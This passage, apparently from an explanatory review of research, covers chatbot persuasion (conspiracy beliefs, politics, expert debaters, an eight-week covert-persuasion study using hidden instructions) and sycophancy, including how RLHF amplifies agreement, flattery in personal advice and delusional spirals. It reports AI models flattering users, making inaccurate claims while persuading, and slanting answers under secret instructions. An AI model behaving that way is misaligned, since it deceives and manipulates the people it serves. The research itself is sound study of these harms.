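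People who trusted AI more were slightly easier to persuade. But when the researchers pooled their data with data from 2024, people with relatively low trust in AI still changed their views by about 11 points. In these conversations, the arguments mattered more than people's opinion of whoever was making them. That counts against the worry that chatbot users who can't judge the evidence simply defer to the machine, though it doesn't show that people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

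### Political opinions and campaign advertisements

Conspiracy theories are in one respect easier to argue against than most political positions, because nearly all the evidence is on one side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position. The models, all now old, ranged from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

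The average chat moved agreement by about 9 points. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Chatting was more persuasive than reading the message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots from four companies with campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues: whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. The chatbots argued for the lower fees and against the higher wage. The figures below are changes in the percentage of people on the chatbot's side, so they aren't comparable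 with the 9 points in the British experiments, which measured average movement along a scale.

| | Lower fees for immigrants | Against the $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The minimum wage advertisement failed to load, so Chen and colleagues substituted an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. This makes the comparison in the second column less reliable than the one in the first. On both issues, the weakest chatbot beat the advertisement, and by a wider margin than the strongest chatbot beat the weakest.

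The comparison also favors the chatbots because the advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words and the participant had to answer. An advertiser can reach millions of people who never agreed to a political discussion. In a second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and newer models, Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

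A skilled human in the same chat window is a fairer comparison for a chatbot than an advertisement, which can't respond. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a person or an AI, without being told which. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

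| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, coached | Eight more hours with a tool showing what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
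| AI | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 |

The experts had a financial incentive to persuade people, since the best four in each group won up to £1,000 and the debaters also earned bonuses that depended on how they compared with the AI. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI by more than chance would explain. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

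In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group's, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. Donations are better evidence than survey answers, though the money came from the researchers and the amounts were very small.

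These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political chats, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

Conspiracy beliefs remained weaker for two months, while more than half of the change in political opinions disappeared within one month. One possible explanation is that people may remember why a piece of evidence is wrong, but keep hearing opposing arguments after their view of something like a tax has shifted. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The studies also used different models, questions and populations, which could account for the difference.

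### Claims, length and direct answers

The human persuaders were at a disadvantage in length and speed. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI chats to human length and speed, and in those chats the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. When human and AI conversations were grouped, the average number of claims in a group very closely predicted how persuasive its conversations were. In the earlier British experiments, too, telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked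 best of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the person's moral values and listening sympathetically, as some canvassers do, both worked less well than the plain instruction.

This can be reconciled with the conspiracy experiment, which found no loss of persuasion from halving the length of the AI's replies. The shorter replies there still contained 18 claims per conversation, down from 26. The limit in the contest with debaters was much tighter, cutting the AI's output from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350. Even so, the AI kept about 70% of its effect with a third of the claims and less than a fifth of the words. Each further claim probably adds less than the one before, and a test with a few hundred people could easily be too small to detect the loss from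 cutting 26 claims to 18.

It is still unclear why more claims are more persuasive, and the data cannot distinguish between three possible explanations. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves, which would be the least reassuring explanation.

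Relevance matters too, though researchers have measured it less well. The writer of a standard leaflet about the moon landing has to guess which photograph bothers the reader. In the conspiracy experiments, the model was given each person's own evidence and could respond to it. This may be why a single message in those experiments had about 79% of the effect of a dialogue, while one-way messages on British politics, which were not tailored to the reader's reasons, had only about 70%. The difference is small and the studies differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

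All such explanations are hard to establish because, as Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, researchers can randomly assign a chatbot's instructions but not the conversation, since the participant writes half of it. In their example, a therapist calms down a conversation with a rude chatbot, while an internet troll escalates it. Similarly, a curious person asks more questions, receives more claims and may have been easier to persuade from the start. Comparing whole groups with different instructions removes much of this problem, but an instruction to supply facts changes the tone and length of replies as well as the number of claims. The limit on speed and length also changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated.

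Instructing a model to supply facts does not always make it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues used the same instruction, GPT-4.1's persuasive effect dropped from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, while the other three models became slightly more persuasive. The finding that supplying facts increases persuasion on average is well supported, but a campaign could not count on one prompt to produce that increase in every model.

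### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the British conversations, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

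The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive options they had tested. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points instead of 9.4. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. Each person would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of 5, so it is hard to say whether they would end up knowing more or less.

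Inaccuracy may be a side effect of making many claims. A model that has to produce twenty points in favour of a bus subsidy will run out of solid ones. Supporting this explanation, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make things up also did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

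In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. The method that talks people out of false beliefs can therefore also talk them into false beliefs, depending mostly on how the company or campaign trains and instructs the model.

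This weakens Dan Williams's argument that commercial incentives will keep chatbots accurate, because on political questions these participants mostly failed to notice errors.

### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive, although public worry about AI persuasion often centres on chatbots that use personal data to target each voter's weaknesses. In some tests they gave the model the person's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. In others they trained models on conversations labelled with people's age, gender, politics and other details, or used those details to choose the most promising of a dozen or more possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to supply information added 2.3 points.

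The experiments compared chats in which the chatbot had a file on the user with chats in which it did not. In both, participants could raise their own objections and get answers. Someone who opposes a new railway because of the noise will usually say so within a message or two, and the file then adds little. The experiments therefore suggest that a database of voters helps persuasion less than people feared, but not that answering a person's reasons directly is ineffective. They also provide little evidence about a chatbot that has accumulated information about someone over a year and that she trusts with her health and her marriage.

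### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to that situation. It tested a subtler version of the May 2025 edit to Grok's instructions. The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran it on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of those, 4,423 signed up and 3,160 entered the main experiment.

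For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot. The researchers paid them for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and people who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided people at random into three groups for eight weeks:

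- The covert group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The open group (632 people) also had the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view.

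The model had secret instructions to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, then add one or two sentences. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if the subject didn't fit. All participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it connects to many everyday subjects, both of which should make covert persuasion easier.

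| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised effect (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, towards the side argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the weekly surveys, which had only one question, never detected it. It is also smaller than the 0.12 by which seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved an index of political opinions in 2023. The two experiments measured different things, but the difference makes sense because a ranked feed can show a political post to someone who opened the app to see holiday photos, while a covert chatbot has to wait until the user mentions money.

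### How much of the effect depends on exposure

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic questions to everyone's home page, and the figure rose to 60% by the end of the experiment. Even with these additions, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

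The effect of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% of the covert group who never met the topic. If those people were completely unaffected, the effect on the rest was:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057

Velez and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 0.068. They count a person as exposed only if the chatbot argued the intended side, not if it just mentioned the subject. Among people who finished the study, assignment to the covert group raised the share exposed by 51 percentage points.

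Both figures are far below 0.36, so the rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain their smaller effect. If they had been as strong as the open conversation but had reached only 51% of people, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18. The actual effect was a fifth of that, so each exposure also had less effect. The covert passages naming basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing may also have mattered, because many people saw the covert arguments weeks before the final survey, while the open group answered immediately.

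The same numbers show how few people an open campaign would need to reach. If a fraction *f* of users had the open conversation and everyone else was unaffected, the average effect would match the covert one when:

*f* × 0.36 = 0.034, so *f* ≈ 0.09

About one user in eleven would be enough, assuming that those users responded as strongly as paid participants did and that nobody else reacted to news that the chatbot was campaigning. This estimate also uses the open effect at its peak. If only 40% of the effect remained after a month, as in the British experiments with GPT-4o, open conversations held a month before the survey would need to reach about 24% of users.

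A less publicised finding of the study, that a chatbot with secret instructions could shift opinions, is more worrying than the headline result. During the familiarisation period, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the chatbot on a different subject, whether social media is good for mental health. It argued that it is to half of the participants and gave the other half a balanced account. This time the researchers paid people to bring the subject up. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks.

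This persuasion was as covert as the remarks on basic income but about five times as effective, because people had asked about the subject and got a whole answer. The ratio is rough, since the two tests covered different issues and the researchers had not registered this one in advance. Still, the result suggests that hidden slant matters most when people ask about the subject themselves. People rarely raise politics unprompted, which limits the damage for now, but a company that wanted to influence them would do better to slant its chatbot's answers to political questions than to insert opinions into unrelated answers, such as recipes.

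Even with the restrained version, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 standard deviations on each question. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they did not use it less during the experiment, when they were being paid.

The study covers one low-profile issue. Most people have firmer views on abortion or a presidential race and would notice an attempt to sway them sooner, so the effect would probably be smaller there. But a real company could slant its chatbot's answers on many subjects at once, train the model to persuade instead of just adding a paragraph of instructions, and continue for years. Participants were more Democratic than voters in general and knew they might see persuasive material. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey a month later but dropped it because the first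 effect was very small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

### A warning before the conversation

If covert persuasion is possible, a simple defence would be to tell people about it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a short notice warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5, and in nearly all cases the model argued against their view.

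Overall, people who saw a warning changed their minds 48% less than people who did not (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

This is in some tension with the conspiracy experiment, in which people who were told that the AI would try to change their minds still moved by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the notice. Costello and colleagues estimated a 97% or higher chance that at least half of the effect survived. One important difference is that their notice disclosed the AI's purpose, while Orchinik and Rand's also gave people a reason to doubt the information. The topics differed too. Someone who suspects a chatbot's motives can still accept its explanation of a photograph of the moon. But housing policy has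 good arguments on both sides, so someone who suspects that the chatbot has left out half of them has a sensible reason to hold back.

A warning doesn't identify which claims are false, so it may also make people less receptive to accurate information, though Orchinik and Rand did not test this. Their participants read the warning immediately before a single conversation, whereas people soon stop noticing a notice at the bottom of every chat. The companies best placed to display a warning also include any that might have something to hide.

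### Chatbots that defy partisan expectations

Chatbots can also change how people feel about the other party without changing their opinions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and state their position. Each then had a short conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The team randomly assigned both the chatbot's party and whether it agreed, which are hard to separate in real life because people from the other party usually disagree.

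Kim and colleagues used participants whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them as the comparison group. When the chatbot came from the other party but agreed with participants, affective polarisation was 5.3 points lower, or about 11% of its starting level, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. They also thought the other party's supporters were closer to them on the issue. When the chatbot came from their own party but disagreed with them, affective polarisation was 3.1 points lower, but mostly because they liked their own party less.

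When a chatbot from the other party disagreed with people, as they would expect, it also lowered their affective polarisation by 3 points. That effect disappeared among people who had correctly understood the chatbot's position, and the researchers suspect that its politeness was responsible. Surprising chatbots still lowered polarisation by 2.7 points more than unsurprising ones in a direct comparison, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

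Participants' own positions did not change measurably in any group. This is the reverse of the experiment on X's ranked feed, where opinions changed but dislike of the other party did not. A study that measures only opinions or only feelings toward the other party can therefore easily miss the effect of a chatbot or a feed. The warmer feelings toward the other party had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least a month later. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, which would matter to a company that depends on repeat visits.

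## Experiments with chatbots that agree with the user

In most persuasion experiments, the chatbots argued against people because researchers told them to. Without such instructions, a chatbot is more likely to agree too readily than to argue too much. This matters for the dispute over convergence because a chatbot that agrees with everyone gives different answers to people who disagree with each other.

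### How training rewards agreement

Because developers train chatbots partly on raters' choices between answers, a model learns to agree if raters tend to pick agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias in those choices can grow into a large one in the chatbot. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.)

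Suppose a user holds a false belief, and before this training the model endorses it in 30% of its answers. Raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 55% of the time, so endorsements get slightly higher scores. In the simplest case, where all endorsements score the same and so do all corrections, the result is:

odds of endorsing after training = odds before × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^β

Here β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Endorsements rise from 30% to 34% when β is 1, and to 76% when β is 10. If raters instead preferred corrections 55% of the time, a β of 10 would cut endorsements to about 5%.

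The result also depends on how often the model endorses the false belief to begin with. A rate of 0.1% of answers would rise to only 0.7% with β at 10. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions the model could easily answer either way, such as who was at fault in a family quarrel.

In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often received higher scores. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score during training.

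In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. The company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

Factors other than ratings also make chatbots agree with users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models agreed with users more as they got larger, and that instruction tuning, which uses example answers instead of ratings, increased this agreement further. Extra training on artificial examples reduced it.

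### Questions that contain their own answer

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot: "My sister forgot my birthday, so I skipped her party. I was right to set a boundary, wasn't I?" The chatbot replies that protecting his feelings was healthy. If he had written, "One sibling forgot a birthday and the other skipped a party. What should each of them do?", the same chatbot might have suggested that both apologize. Both messages describe the same events, but his use of "right", "boundary" and "wasn't I?" in the first shows which answer he wants. He also left out that his sister was in hospital that week, which the chatbot has no way to find out.

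Tests on factual questions show a similar pattern. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models agreed more with a belief when the user held it than when the user attributed it to someone else. Prithvi Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025) reports that Fanous and colleagues found models gave in more often when users stated their view at the start than when they objected to an answer afterwards.

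### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

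Choosing at random would also have meant siding with about half of those posters, so the Reddit figure could reflect poor judgement as much as flattery. Poor judgement less easily explains the gap on ordinary advice.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how approving replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either an approving or a disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much the approving version changed ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the disapproving one.

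| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. In messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

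These gaps measure the difference between the effects of flattery and criticism. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison model was told to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. If criticism made people doubt themselves, the gap would be large even if flattery had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval.

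### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter by default, they had a second model remove any validating language from its replies. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one in 12 sessions over three weeks.

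Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one did not make people significantly more certain of their views, less intellectually humble or more inclined to rate themselves above average. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured therefore probably came from the critical replies. But if people interpret neutral replies as mild approval, a comparison with a neutral chatbot will understate the effect of flattery.

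Flattery did affect whom people wanted to consult. By the end, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. The chatbot had no memory between sessions. The topics all involved actions that might be unwise, so flattery had more chance to do harm than it would in an average week of chatbot use.

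### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. One group used a chatbot told to validate their view of gun control, another used one told to question it, and a third used the model without special instructions. The control group talked about cats and dogs.

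Prithvi Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. If supporters and opponents of gun control each became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow by about 5 points. That would be a small change for people who started far apart, but it would come from one brief conversation. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

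The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When both chatbots supplied facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one. When neither supplied facts, the researchers found no difference. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. This matches the persuasion experiments, in which evidence accounted for most of the effect, and it suggests that a chatbot that never complimented its users could still influence their political beliefs.

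### Whether people can tell

People notice that a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them but don't seem to regard this as a fault. In the three-week study, participants' ratings of how much their chatbot validated or challenged them matched the version they had. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

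Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a person had written the chatbot's reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted it less, but its approval influenced them just as much.

Many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot when they can compare it with others. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels and pick one to continue with. People picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

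### Factual questions

Models sometimes also agree with users who are wrong about facts, which makes their flattery about quarrels matter more for public knowledge. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, three of the same researchers, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), asked models factual questions with and without a line stating a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X". Errors that appeared only with the added line must have come from the user's belief, because ignorance would produce errors in both versions. The researchers found that training a model to sound warmer can increase these errors.

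Prithvi Iyer reports that when Fanous and colleagues tested models on mathematics and medicine, objections that included a citation were the most likely to change a model's answer from right to wrong. A user who cites a bad article about vitamin D is therefore more likely to mislead a chatbot than one who simply disagrees.

A chatbot can also flatter through its choice of examples. In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, people tried to discover the rule behind number sequences with help from an ordinary GPT model. Their confidence in their guess rose by 5.4 points over three rounds, a standardised effect of 0.24. Practice might explain some of that increase, but random sequences that fit the true rule showed people numbers their guess did not predict.

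### Memory and long conversations

In most of these experiments, the chatbot had no history with the user. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, an average of 90 queries each, then compared the personal advice that models gave with and without that history. Another model judged whether the advice ever suggested the user had done something wrong.

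Adding a memory profile, a short summary of information about the user, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout agreed more when given the full conversations, but not when given the profile. Llama and Gemini also agreed more after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of the increase comes from having any long history. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profile.

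For political explanations, the 38 students rated how closely answers from GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude reflected their own views. The answers moved towards a student's politics only when the model could infer those politics. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%. Answers scored about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale when the model inferred the student's politics correctly than when it inferred them wrongly. These figures are rough because the sample was small.

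### Whether newer models flatter less

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the best recent measurement of sycophancy in real use, though it covers only one company's products. Researchers used software to sort a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model graded these and found sycophancy in 9%. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against an answer, compared with 9% when they did not.

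Anthropic then trained its next models on artificial conversations about relationships in which users push back. To test the models, the company had them continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

These figures come from a company grading its own models with its own software. If the test included conversations in which Opus 4.6 had failed, the comparison would also favour the newer model. The 9% isn't comparable to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because they chose cases in which the user was wrong. Still, the drop in Claude's sycophancy and the steadiness of GPT-5.1 suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy when they try.

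### Reports of delusional spirals

In the most alarming cases, people exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot and came to believe that it was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. One began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

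More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations went on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

These case reports can't show how common such spirals are, because the researchers found people through a support group, journalists and public appeals, and dropped logs that showed no delusions. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. The nineteen logs are compatible with one in a million of them having had such an experience, which would mean over a thousand cases, or one in a thousand, which would mean over a million.

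The logs also can't show that flattery caused the delusions. The study has no comparison group of ordinary long conversations, which may contain plenty of flattery too, and someone who is already becoming ill may write in ways that prompt it. *Technological folie à deux* simulated the process with a language model playing an employee whose colleagues had left them out of lunch. In the example it gives, the employee's suspicions and the chatbot's replies reinforced each other, and both became more paranoid. This shows how a spiral could develop, but the simulated employee was prone to confirmation bias, and real people have friends who may interrupt the spiral.

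### How this differs from a filter bubble

A feed can show a user many posts that agree with his views on immigration, but none about whether he was right to skip his sister's party. A chatbot can write that agreement on request, even for a theory that no one else believes.

In a feed, other people can also see the agreement and dispute it. If the man posted his complaint, his sister's friends could reply that she had been in hospital. In a private chat, any correction has to come from the model. Grok's public replies on X are an exception, since anyone reading the thread can dispute them. A chatbot's agreement has no likes or comments to make it more convincing, but people who consider the chatbot objective may be convinced without them.

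Chatbots and ranked feeds differ less in their effect on political beliefs. The chatbots that made attitudes more extreme did so by presenting facts from one side, as a filter bubble does.

The claim that chatbots bring views together is therefore weakest for private disputes. If the man and his sister each describe their quarrel to a chatbot, both may become more certain that they were right. On public questions, the ordinary GPT-4o did not push people apart, and Jain and colleagues measured only a partial political slant towards the user. Answers that lean part of the way towards each user slow convergence but do not reverse it, as with the two neighbours who disagreed about vitamin D.

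People's views would move further apart if many of them used chatbots as one-sided as the ones Rathje and colleagues built. Companies have some reason to offer such chatbots, since participants in that study preferred them and Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more willing to return to a flattering model. But because a few companies supply most chatbots, one change in training can also reduce flattery for millions of people, including those who would not have chosen a less agreeable model.

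## Experiments comparing chatbot answers with search results

The experiments on feeds compared one version of a feed with another, and most of those on chatbots compared one chatbot with another or with a human. A direct test would randomly assign people to learn about the same subjects from either a feed or a chatbot for several weeks, then measure their beliefs. The closest comparison tested in several large experiments is between chatbots and search engines.

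Both search results and feeds leave the reader to weigh separate sources, but people who search choose the question and don't see likes or friends' comments. These experiments therefore test the effect of replacing several sources with one written answer, but not the effect of asking a chatbot about vitamin D instead of seeing a stranger's post about it in a feed.

### One-sided questions

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 115 people in the United States researched a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. One group used a conventional search engine, another chatted with GPT-4, and a third chatted with a version of GPT-4 that linked to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 articles for each topic, split roughly equally between the two sides,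 and the researchers told both chatbots to stay neutral.

The researchers labelled each query by whether it leaned towards the participant's existing view. For example, a query about the benefits of student loan forgiveness was one-sided if it came from a supporter. The researchers then took the share of queries that leaned towards the participant's view and subtracted the share that leaned the other way. They did the same for the sentences in the essays.

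In a second experiment, 148 new people used deliberately biased chatbots. The chatbots retrieved only neutral articles and articles from one side, and had instructions to favor that side. The table shows results from both experiments, with attitude change measured on a six-point scale.

| System | Net one-sided queries | Net one-sided essay sentences | Attitude change towards own side |
|---|---|---|---|
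| Search engine | 1.5% | 35.4% | 0.03 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.0% | 34.8% | 0.08 |
| Neutral chatbot with links | 16.2% | 34.8% | −0.08 |
| Chatbot biased towards the user's view | 42.9% | 51.7% | 0.27 |
| Chatbot biased against the user's view | 12.3% | 15.6% | 0.08 |

People made about three and a half queries each, so the 15% figure for the neutral chatbot means roughly one extra one-sided question for every two people. People may ask such questions because they write to a chatbot in full sentences, as they would to a person, and include their opinions.

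The chatbot users' one-sided questions did not lead to more one-sided essays or attitudes. One possible reason is that search engine users were also selective, but in choosing which articles to open. On average, they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed. Leaving out neutral articles, that is a lean of about 15% towards their own views, similar to the lean in the chatbot users' questions. Using a chatbot may therefore have shifted people's selectiveness from the articles they opened to the questions they asked, without increasing it.

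One result does suggest polarisation. After the task, participants read two new articles, one from each side, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Search engine users agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one, compared with about 1.8 points more for users of a neutral chatbot. Sharma and colleagues attribute this difference to one-sided questioning. But they randomly assigned the systems, not the questions, so Fresh and Shin's warning about conversation experiments applies here too. Each group also had only about 40 people.

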